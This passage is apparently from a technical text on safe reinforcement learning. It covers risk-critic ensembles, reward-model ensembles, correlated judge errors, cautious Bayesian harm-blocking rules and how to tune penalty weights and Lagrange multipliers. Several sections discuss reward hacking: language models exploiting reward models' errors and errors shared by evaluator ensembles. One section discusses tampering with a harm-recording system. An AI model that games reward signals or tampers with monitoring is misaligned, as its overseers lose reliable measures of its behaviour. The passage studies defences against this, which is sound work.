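If R is the mean prediction and D is the standard deviation, the penalised score already includes the mean plus λ₃/λ₂ times the standard deviation. With the earlier weights of λ₂ = 60 and λ₃ = 50, this ratio is 0.83. If A and B have the same task value and irreversibility but disagreement penalties of 3.8 and 0.2, the policy at temperature 1 picks A 2.7% of the time instead of half the time, as it would without those penalties.

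The standard deviation doesn't show whether a dissenting model's prediction is higher or lower than the rest. It is 7.6 percentage points whether one of five models predicts 20% and the others 1%, or four predict 20% and one predicts 1%. In the second case, the mean plus one standard deviation is 23.8%, which is higher than any model predicted. The standard deviation also shrinks as the ensemble grows if only one model disagrees. With one model at 20% and n − 1 models at 1%, it is 19 × √(n − 1)/n percentage points, which falls from 7.6 with five models to 1.9 with a hundred.

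The maximum stays at 20% however many models give lower estimates. Adding models can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a single badly trained model can make a safe action look dangerous. The share of vetoes limits each model's influence but depends heavily on the threshold. Action A looks worse at a threshold of 10%, while action B looks worse at 3%. The maximum makes most sense when the highest estimate may reflect something the other models haven't learned, and the standard deviation when the differences are mostly training noise.

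### What ensembles achieve

In safe reinforcement learning, several risk critics usually assess an action's effects. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four and uses their highest cost prediction to decide whether an action is safe. The paper calls this a heuristic for making underestimates less likely, not a guarantee.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports better safety in tests on running robots with speed limits and on simulated driving, and results at least equal to the best existing method on navigation. Its main stated limitation is the reliability of its uncertainty estimates. All its critics are trained on the same pooled predictions, so they may agree too closely on unfamiliar actions, where their disagreement matters most. One suggested remedy is random priors, which add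 a different fixed random function to each critic so that their predictions differ until data bring them into agreement.

Ensembles of reward models give clearer numbers. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. A language model trained to get high predicted ratings eventually produces answers that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

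Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters, and in some tests flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They compared the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, and a score that penalises disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

In the first test, a language model generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and the program kept the one with the best score. All three rules did better than a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

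In the second test, Coste and colleagues trained the language model with PPO. The lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a penalty of 0.01 on divergence from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to eliminate overoptimisation, and performance fell noticeably.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the first phase of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final phase. Even the better ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made similar mistakes.

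*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the approval of four models from different developers, including the model in training. The average kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on school maths problems fell. The experiment used only the average, so it doesn't show how a penalty for disagreement between the models would have performed.

### When the assessors are wrong together

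The main objection to measuring danger by disagreement is that models trained on the same data share errors and can agree on a wrong answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part specific to that judge. The spread of the judges' scores depends only on the specific parts, so it contains no information about the shared error, and a search for high-scoring answers can exploit that error without increasing the spread.

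Suppose the errors of n models average zero, each has standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average's error is then σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], while the expected variance between the models is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. For five models, the square roots are:

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45σ | 0.89σ |
| 0.65 | 0.85σ | 0.53σ |
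| 0.9 | 0.96σ | 0.28σ |

As the correlation rises, the average becomes less accurate and the disagreement penalty shrinks.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because if chance decides an event, two perfect forecasters who both predict 50% miss by the same amount in the same direction.

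That excuse doesn't apply to questions with fixed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between their errors, after limiting the influence of extreme questions. If the errors were independent, averaging the 15 models' estimates should cut their bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. In two of the paper's data sets, averaging cut it by factors of only 1.00 and 1.04.

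Using more accurate models may not make disagreement better at revealing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

The problem also occurs outside language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that a combined forecast of COVID-19 had 34% less error than a simple baseline, barely better than the best single forecast at 33%. It estimates that the improvement would be 97% if the forecasts' errors were independent and unbiased. That looks too high, since averaging 28 forecasts that are each 13% better than the baseline should give about 0.87/√28 = 0.16 of the baseline's error, an improvement of 84%, but this is still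 far above 34%.

Averaging an ensemble's rewards still removes the part of the error that members don't share, though not the part that they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if an averaged reward is close to the true one, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and it derives how fast averaging reduces the difference between the two. This explains why Coste and colleagues saw real improvements.

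Another reply is to use more varied assessors. In the estimation study, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Variety therefore helps, but errors correlated at 0.59 are still far from independent.

A designer could also measure the correlation between the models' errors on test cases and scale up the penalty accordingly. According to the formula, the average of five models is typically wrong by half their spread if the errors are independent, and by 1.6 times their spread if the correlation is 0.65. But scaling doesn't help when all five models make the same wrong prediction about an action, because their spread is zero and so the penalty stays zero.

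Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together, a result by Chen (2026) that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites. If three models each fail half the time and any two fail independently, all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never, so the designer has to count joint failures directly.

Dissent from a minority can still be valuable, but it is of little use unless the designer can tell which dissenters to trust. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weak support for letting one dissenter block an action, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

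### Rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts harm

The Bayesian approach weights dissenting theories by the evidence for them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the correct member's.

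The rule ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. This stops far-fetched theories from ruling out every action. The rule rejects an action if any remaining theory predicts a probability of harm above a threshold C.

Suppose four theories predict a 1% risk and have a probability of 24% each, while a fifth predicts 20% and has a probability of 4%. The weighted average risk is 1.8%, so a rule based on the average would allow the action at C = 5%. The rule that uses α also allows it when α = 0.1, because the fifth theory is too improbable to count, but rejects it when α = 0.03, because the fifth theory then counts.

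Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk among the remaining theories. This holds even when the agent's own actions affect what data it sees. The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, the probabilities to be calculated accurately, and the data to carry information about harm. The required α can also be extremely small. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a million and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100 million, so the rule keeps many theories with very little support.

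The rule was tested on a softmax policy at temperature 2. The agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. The agent considered 1,024 possible reward patterns. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, the rule performed much like one based on the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

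The experiment therefore shows the guarantee's drawbacks more clearly than its benefits. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the guarantee is non-trivial only if α is below about 0.001. The threshold C also has to be small, because it applies to each action separately and the risks accumulate over a run. At C = 10%, even a rule that used the true risks led to many explosions.

More data can't settle every disagreement between theories. In one theory the harm signal means that harm has occurred, and in another it means only that the recording system has registered harm. Their predictions are identical until the recording system fails. As long as the cautious rule keeps both theories, it can reject tampering with the recording system if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

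*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to reward. Its agent collects the models of the world it considers most probable until their total probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. It sometimes defers to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

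For each event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, the safety argument uses a model identical to the true world except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Past data can't refute this model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either avoids the action or defers to the mentor, without anyone having to describe the catastrophe in advance.

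The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the plausibility of the catastrophe model relative to the true model. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, lowering this bound to 5% requires β = 0.9999995. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models and that a program can recognise the event quickly enough. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. However, computing its policy is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

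Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, and it yields to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it yield. To guarantee that the agent is never the first to cause an event whose shortest description takes 100 bits, L must be at least 2^100 (about 10^30) times a constant. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also gives up some harmless actions, and that the ideal version isn't computable.

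Checking before acting can let a cautious agent act much more often. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) allows an action only if it is safe in every plausible state of the world, and otherwise lets the agent make a low-risk check, such as reading a file's ownership before deleting it. In the paper's simulator, acting on the single most plausible state was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. The cautious rule without checks reduced this to 2.5% but declined to act in 52.8% of cases. With up to two checks, it was unsafe in 2.6% of cases and always acted, using 0.55 checks on average. The simulator made this easy, since the true state was always among the states considered and the checks always gave correct answers.

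Even perfect Bayesian reasoning can be wrong when the data are poor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes blocking actions using a single predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian answer. Its safety argument excludes harm caused by honest mistakes that result from too little data. If a hazard is absent from the data, every reasonable hypothesis may fail to predict it, and so may every member of an ensemble.

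### Judges who disagree about values

Suppose two engineers give different scores to a proposal to cut a district's power for an hour to protect the grid. If they disagree about whether the hospital's backup generator works, a test can resolve the disagreement. If they agree on every consequence but disagree about whether protecting the grid justifies an hour without power, more data won't bring their scores closer together.

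A single danger score per judge can hide disagreement about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose one judge sees a 10% chance of a harm rated 10, and another sees a 1% chance of a harm rated 100. Both arrive at an expected harm of 1, so D is zero, but the first judge's probability multiplied by the second judge's rating gives 10. Asking each judge for the probability and the severity of each outcome separately reveals the disagreement.

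The spread in the probabilities belongs in D, because a wide spread means the agent should find out more. The ratings belong in the danger term R, where somebody has to decide how to combine them. Averaging lets a large majority outweigh the few people who would bear the harm, while taking the maximum gives every judge a veto. Penalising the spread of ratings instead favours the action that judges disagree about least. That action may not be inaction, because some judges may object strongly to leaving the grid at risk.

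The reward-model experiments don't address this problem. Coste and colleagues represented human disagreement by flipping labels at random, which treats the minority's labels as mistakes. If a quarter of the raters consistently held different values, reward models trained on everyone's pooled labels could all learn the majority's preference. The ensemble would then show little disagreement even though the raters disagreed.

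## Setting the penalty weights

A penalty weight is measured in units of task value. A weight of 158 on the probability of a fall counts a fall as a loss of 158 units, about as much as the robot at the drop earns from 16 trips along the direct route. If a wrecked robot costs its owner more than 16 trips are worth, the weight is too low.

### What the units do

Rescaling the rewards changes the effect of a penalty weight. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the direct route is worth 100, the detour 80 and waiting 60. With a temperature of 1 and a weight of 100 on fall risk, the direct route now scores 95 and the detour 79.9. The robot takes the direct route almost every time and falls on 5% of decisions, up from 0.3%.

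Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that multiplying the rewards by a constant leaves the best policy under a cost limit unchanged but multiplies the penalty weight that policy needs by the same constant. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, the temperature of a softmax policy must also rise tenfold, because otherwise the robot would take the detour almost every time.

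The weight also depends on the unit of risk. If the risk critic outputs percentage points instead of probabilities, a weight of 100 becomes 1. If the critic predicts risk over a whole day instead of after one decision, no simple conversion exists, and the designer has to set the weight again.

### Choosing a weight for the robot

In the earlier calculation, the direct route also had a disagreement penalty of 1.5, which held its probability to 1.1%. With a weight of 100 on fall risk and no other penalty, the direct route scores 5, the detour 7.9 and waiting 6, and the robot goes direct 4.6% of the time. At temperature 1, other weights give:

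| Weight | Direct route | Detour | Wait | Falls per 1,000 decisions | Average task value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 43.5 | 9.70 |
| 50 | 35.8% | 56.2% | 8.0% | 18.5 | 8.56 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 83.0% | 12.4% | 3.1 | 7.84 |
| 158 | 0.3% | 86.1% | 13.6% | 1.0 | 7.73 |
| 179 | 0.1% | 86.0% | 13.9% | 0.91 | 7.72 |
| 500 | 0% | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.82 | 7.64 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.73 | 7.46 |
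| 2,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 7.00 |

A designer with a harm budget d, in falls per decision, can solve for the weight. After subtracting 10 from every value, the fall risk equals d when

0.05·e^(−0.05λ) + 0.001·e^(−2−0.001λ) = d·[e^(−0.05λ) + e^(−2−0.001λ) + e^(−4)]

When the budget d is 0.001, it equals the detour's risk, so the two detour terms cancel. That leaves 0.049·e^(−0.05λ) = 0.001·e^(−4), so λ = 20 × (4 + ln 49), or about 158.

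For d = 0.0005, the weight must be so large that the robot almost never takes the direct route. The equation then reduces to e^(−2−0.001λ) = e^(−4), which gives λ = 2,000. Halving the budget therefore multiplies the weight by almost 13, from 158. At a weight of 158, 86% of the remaining falls come from the detour, and the robot can reduce those only by waiting more often. A weight of 2,000 lowers the detour's score to 6, the same as waiting, so the robot waits half the time.

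When a small change in the budget requires a very large change in the weight, it's usually better to change the options. If a handrail halved the detour's risk, a weight of 179 would meet the smaller budget, and the average task value would be 7.74 instead of 7.00.

The weight needed also depends on the temperature. At a weight of 179, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the probability of the direct route from 0.1% to 2.4% and roughly doubles the falls, to 1.9 per 1,000 decisions. Reducing that probability to 0.1% again takes a weight of about 308, which is less than double because the higher temperature also reduces the effect of the direct route's higher task value.

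### Constrained policies

The robot has one state and three actions, so its weight comes from a short equation. In larger problems the designer usually fixes the budget and lets an algorithm search for the weight while the policy learns. The result is a constrained policy, trained to earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays within the harm budget. If J_R is the policy's expected reward and J_C its expected cost, the problem is to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

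L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

For a fixed λ, λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is the same as solving the penalised problem. The search for λ then minimises this maximum over λ ≥ 0. At the solution, λ is zero if the cost is within the budget without any penalty. Otherwise, λ is positive and the cost equals the budget. For the robot, a budget of 0.05 needs no penalty, and a budget of 0.001 needs λ = 158.

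This λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost limit, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. λ also approximates the gain from loosening the budget. Raising the robot's budget from 0.001 to 0.0011 would improve its objective (task value plus the entropy term) by about 0.015. The budget is too strict if nobody would give up 158 units of this objective to prevent a fall, and too loose if people would give up far more.

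The standard update compares the measured cost with the budget after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

where η is the step size. With a budget of 0.001, a step size of 1,000 and exact measurements, the robot's weight goes from 0 to 42, 64, 75 and 82, then climbs more slowly as falls become rarer. With a step size of 10,000 it jumps to 425 at the first update. Coming back down to 200 then takes about 150 updates, because the measured cost can exceed a small budget by a lot but can never be more than 0.001 below it. For rare failures, then, the update raises the weight quickly and lowers it very slowly.

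Real measurements are also noisy. A robot that falls at exactly the budgeted rate would have no falls in 37% of batches of 1,000 decisions, and each of those batches would lower the weight.

A search for λ isn't always necessary. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, define the budget as a maximum probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal. If the transition probabilities are known, they can find the best policy by linear programming, with the budget as a constraint. If the agent has to learn the probabilities, their method adds three times the estimation error bound to each action's risk before comparing the total with the budget. The method needs a finite list of states, which rules out most robots with cameras or continuous controls.

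### Why the weight oscillates

In practice the policy takes time to respond to a new weight, so the weight overshoots. It keeps rising while the cost is above the budget and peaks when the cost has come down to the budget. With the weight this high, the policy goes on becoming more cautious and the cost drops well below the budget. The weight then falls until the cost is back at the budget. By then the weight is at its lowest, so the cost rises past the budget again.

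Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a standard problem in control engineering. The usual update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller produces exactly this pattern, with the weight lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Their remedy is the PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the present violation and another for how fast the cost is rising:

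λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the measured cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are settings.

For example, suppose the budget is 25, K_P = K_D = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and the running total is 100. If the cost rises from 35 to 40, then Δ is 15, I becomes 115 and ∂ is 5, so the weight is 1.5 + 1.15 + 0.5 = 3.15. If the cost then drops to 20, the weight falls to −0.5 + 1.10 + 0 = 0.6. With the integral term alone, the weight would have fallen only from 1.15 to 1.10. The integral term is still needed because only it can keep the weight above zero once the cost stays at the budget.

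Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on simulated robots from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. The proportional term damped the oscillations in all four environments studied in detail, over a wide range of K_I. Without the proportional term, a large K_I of 0.1 also removed the oscillations, but the weight then swung between extremes from one update to the next and the return was lower. The derivative term stopped the cost from overshooting the limit at the start of training.

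Other work changes the integral term or the controller. The running total grows too fast when the budget is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, so *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average of recent violations. This limits the growth, but when violations fall to zero, so does the average, and the weight falls with it. If the task needs a positive weight, the cost can therefore only settle somewhat above the budget.

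*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this method. So far, the evidence for it comes only from simulations.

An unstable weight directly affects a softmax policy, because every change in the weight changes the action probabilities. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports this instability in policies that sample from a Boltzmann distribution using a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into actions step by step. The paper's method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation and, according to Stooke and colleagues' analysis, damps oscillations similarly to the proportional term. In the paper's timing test on Safety Gym, training took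 28.6 seconds, compared with 10.5 for soft actor-critic with an ordinary multiplier. Most of the extra time comes from the diffusion model, since soft actor-critic with the augmented Lagrangian took 10.1 seconds.

Convergence proofs for these methods generally need the penalty weight, or multiplier, to change slowly. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The survey also covers methods that learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be heavy near a ledge and light in an empty corridor. Stooke and colleagues note that when the multiplier changes slowly, many unsafe versions of the policy may run before the penalty takes full effect.

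### Methods without a running multiplier

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and others in 2017, applies the cost limit at every policy update. It searches a small region around the old policy, called the trust region, for the best new policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. Simple approximations of reward and cost are fairly accurate within this region, so the policy should stay close to the limit throughout training. CPO needs more computation at each step, but according to Stooke and colleagues, simple multiplier methods did as well or better in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym.

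Penalty-function methods keep a fixed weight but apply the penalty only when the policy is over the cost limit. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, P3O adds η·max(0, x) to the loss, where η here is the penalty factor. Below the limit, the penalty is zero and the agent pursues only reward. At the limit, the slope of the penalty with respect to x jumps from 0 to η, which can destabilise training.

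*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) smooths out the jump in the penalty's slope at the limit. Its method, IP3O, keeps the penalty ηx above the limit, where x is the cost minus the limit. Below the limit, it replaces the flat part with ηα(exp(x/α) − 1), which is negative and so acts as a small reward for staying under. The pressure towards lower cost there is η·exp(x/α). With α = 0.5, this is 14% of full strength at 1 unit under the limit and 2% at 2 units under, so the agent has some incentive to reduce cost near the limit but almost none far below it.

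Hazra and colleagues give a theorem that the method solves the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the optimum. This is the standard condition for a penalty with a sharp corner, like P3O's. It fits IP3O's smooth penalty less well, because the policy settles where η·exp(x/α) equals the multiplier. If η is twice the multiplier, the cost ends up about 0.69α below the limit, which is safe but loses some reward. The designer also needs to know roughly how large the multiplier is to meet the condition, even though the penalty was meant to avoid the search for it.

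In experiments, IP3O had the fewest violations overall on running robots with speed limits (α = 0.5) and on a set of tasks in the Bullet simulator (α = 1.0). On Safety Gymnasium navigation (α = 0.1), it had slightly more than the best method. With α = 0.1, the running robots earned more reward but often broke the speed limit, so α needs tuning much as a penalty weight does.

### How fixed and automatic weights compare

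The most thorough comparison of ways to set the weight is *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and used the results to pick the fixed weight that should just meet each cost limit. They then compared these weights with the standard update, which they call gradient ascent, and with a PID update. Each task had two cost limits, and each result is an average over ten training runs, with 2,480 runs in the whole study.

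Counting over the 16 combinations of task and limit gives:

| Way of setting the weight | Average cost within the limit | Best return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID | 9 of 16 | 6 |

In the remaining case, the Goal1 navigation task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Gradient ascent never exceeded a limit by more than 11%, but the PID update had an average cost of 27.5 on Goal1 with a limit of 10.

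Spoor and colleagues tested PID control at only one setting, so their result doesn't show that it is worse in general. They set K_P and K_I both to 0.0001 and used no derivative term, while the gradient update had a step size of 0.035. The PID version therefore added up violations 350 times more slowly, which may well explain why it went over the limit so often. Stooke and colleagues got their good results with K_P at 0.25 or 1.

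A carefully chosen fixed weight did surprisingly badly. On the Circle1 task, it produced an average cost of 4.75, far below the limit of 25. With the four-legged Ant and the same limit, the cost was 0.5 and the return was −2,602, while the PID agent stayed within the limit and had a return of 3,332. This was partly because Spoor and colleagues picked each weight from smoothed curves, and results varied widely between training runs. They also found that an automatic weight can beat the best fixed one because the agent learns along a different path. If the weight starts low, the agent can learn the task before the penalty becomes heavy.

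Tightening the safety limit reduced return much more on some tasks than on others. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut the gradient-ascent agent's return from 22.8 to 6.6 on Goal1 but made no real difference on Circle1. A weight that works on one task therefore gives little guidance for another, and a test at a single limit can make a method look better or worse than it is. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits. They also ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that fewer individual runs exceed the required limit.

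### When a finite penalty is enough

A designer might prefer a penalty so large that failing is never worthwhile. This works in a deterministic world, where each action has one certain outcome, for an agent that always takes the best action. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Massiani and others on safe value functions, which showed that above some finite penalty, the best policy for the penalised problem is also the best policy among those that never fail.

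The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by failing, and discounting means that later failures need larger penalties. If an action gains 10 units now but makes a failure certain n steps later, the failure penalty p has to satisfy γ^n·p > 10, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95, p has to exceed 10 for an immediate failure, 28 for a failure 20 steps later and about 1,700 for one 100 steps later. Massiani and colleagues say that the required penalty grows exponentially with the longest time an agent can be doomed before it fails. A risk critic that looks far enough ahead is also useful here, because a penalty that starts when the agent becomes doomed can be much smaller than one that starts when it fails.

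The robot's world isn't deterministic, and even its detour has some risk. If the robot always took the action with the highest score, it would choose the detour over the direct route at weights above 2/0.049, or about 41. Between 41 and 2,000, it would always take the detour and fall once in 1,000 decisions on average. Above 2,000, it would always wait, so it would never fall but would also never run an errand.

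The same weights protect a softmax robot much less. At a weight of 50, the detour is its most likely action, but it still takes the direct route 36% of the time and falls in 18.5 of every 1,000 decisions. Since no finite penalty makes a softmax probability zero, Massiani and colleagues prove a weaker result for objectives that include entropy. For any small δ, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action below δ and brings the policy as close as desired to the best safe one.

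That bound applies to each unsafe action separately, so with δ at 0.0001 and 50 unsafe actions in a state, the chance of taking one of them can be as high as 0.5% per decision. The result also covers the policy's mode, which always takes the most likely action. The mode is perfectly safe when the penalty exceeds some finite threshold (again in a deterministic world), so a designer can train with random choices and switch them off before deployment.

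### How temperature and failure penalties interact

Raising the temperature weakens a fixed penalty, as it did for the robot. Massiani and colleagues found the same in a small grid where an agent has to get past a cliff and loses 1 unit of reward per step. As the temperature rose, any fixed penalty for falling eventually stopped being large enough.

Their agent learns long-run values that include future entropy, which makes the effect stronger. In this grid, an agent that falls into the cliff stays there for ever, whichever of the four actions it takes. It can therefore act completely at random and collect the full entropy bonus, as it would at the goal. Only the penalty makes the cliff worse than the goal, and as the temperature rises, the entropy bonus eventually exceeds any fixed penalty for taking risks to reach it. Ending the episode at a failure removes the bonus, which acts as an extra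 penalty that grows automatically with the temperature.

If the penalty is large enough, however, a higher temperature can make the most likely route safer. A square beside the cliff has only three safe actions, so a safe policy's entropy there is at most ln 3 = 1.10, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 in the open. At temperature 4, this difference is worth 1.15 units per step, which is more than what the agent loses by making an extra move. The agent therefore prefers squares in the open, where all four actions are safe. A softmax over ordinary task values doesn't have this advantage, because those values don't include an entropy bonus.

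Massiani and colleagues tested whether the extra distance helps. They trained policies to lean a pendulum towards a target angle without tipping it past 90 degrees, then deployed each policy's mode and added random disturbances to its controls. With disturbances of up to 1.0, half the largest control the agent could apply, policies trained at temperature 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, those trained at 0.2 in 96%, and those trained at 0.4 in practically all.

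For a one-legged hopping robot facing disturbances of up to 0.5, the success rate rose from 31% at temperature 0.1 to 95% at 0.9, then fell to 83% at 1.0. Some of the robots trained at high temperatures stood still. The hopper's failure penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its list of settings, so anyone repeating the test has to try both.

These results support training at a high temperature only when the policy will choose actions deterministically afterwards, because the tests were run without sampling.

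### Combining penalties that overlap

The full score has three weights, and the measures can overlap, as irreversibility and danger do when the robot falls. The easiest way to see what the weights imply is to work out the price of each kind of event. With λ₁ = 40 on irreversibility and λ₂ = 60 on danger:

| Event | Counts in I | Counts in R | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls and can't be recovered | Yes | Yes | 100 |
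| A door locks harmlessly behind the robot | Yes | No | 40 |
| The robot cuts a district's power for an hour | No | Yes | 60 |

Counting the fall twice is a mistake only if 100 is the wrong penalty for a fall. A designer who first sets a penalty of 100 for any failure and then adds 40 for irreversibility penalises each fall by 140. To avoid this, the designer can choose the total penalty for each event first and then solve for the weights. If the penalty should be 158 for a fall and 20 for a locked door, then λ₁ is 20 and λ₂ is 138. If no pair of weights gives all three penalties, the simplest fix is to give the event that doesn't fit a separate penalty.

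Disagreement can overlap with danger too. In the earlier example, one of five models predicted a 20% risk for an action and the others predicted 1%. With λ₂ = 60 and λ₃ = 50, the danger and disagreement terms add up to a penalty of 6.7 if R is the mean prediction. If R is the highest prediction, the danger term alone is 12, and adding the disagreement term makes it 15.8. The maximum already accounts for the outlying prediction, so the designer should use either the mean with the disagreement term or the maximum without it.

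To check whether I, R and D overlap, the designer can compute them for a large set of actions, subtract each state's average, and measure the correlations between the three. The averages are subtracted because only differences within a state affect the softmax. If two terms are almost the same, dropping one and raising the weight on the other should barely change the action probabilities. If the probabilities do change, the cases where they change show what the dropped term contributed.

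Putting the measures on a common scale makes the weights easier to compare. One method is to divide each measure by its typical spread over a fixed set of test states. Rescaling separately within each state would be a mistake, because risks of 0.1% and 0.2% would become 0 and 1, and so would risks of 0% and 50%. The robot would then avoid a 0.2% risk as strongly as a 50% risk.

During training, Stooke and colleagues balance reward against cost by multiplying the cost gradient (the policy change computed from the cost signal) by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. A weight of 1 then gives reward and cost equal influence. When they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a navigation task, learning proceeded almost identically. This makes the settings easier to transfer between tasks, but the weight no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of task value, so the designer can't read it as the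 penalty for a fall.

### Fitting the weights to budgets

With separate budgets for irreversible events and for harm, each weight can follow its own update. This works only if the data contain events that affect one measure without the other. All the robot's irreversible events are falls, so a budget of 0.001 falls requires λ₁ + λ₂ = 158 but doesn't determine how to divide that total between the weights. Weights of 158 and 0 produce the same behaviour at the drop as weights of 0 and 158, but they would produce very different behaviour when the robot had to drill a hole, which is irreversible but harmless. The designer has to include tasks like drilling in the data or fix one of the weights by judgement.

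Summing several signals in one update is simpler but changes the budget. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adjusts a single multiplier using the sum of two gaps. The first is the measured cost minus the budget. The second is a risk score from a model that interprets images, minus a reference level, with the difference multiplied by a constant. The multiplier stops changing when the sum is zero, which can happen when one gap is positive and the other negative. If the constant is 10 and the risk score stays 0.2 below its reference level, the measured cost can settle 2 units over the budget. Separate multipliers prevent a good result on one measure from offsetting a bad result on the other.

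### Fitting the weights to people's choices

Where no budget exists, people can compare pairs of actions, and each answer puts a bound on the weight. Someone who prefers the detour to the direct route values a fall at more than 41 units. If they also prefer the detour to waiting, they value it at less than 2,000. Further questions narrow the range:

| Alternative to the detour | Task value | Fall risk | If the person still prefers the detour |
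|---|---|---|---|
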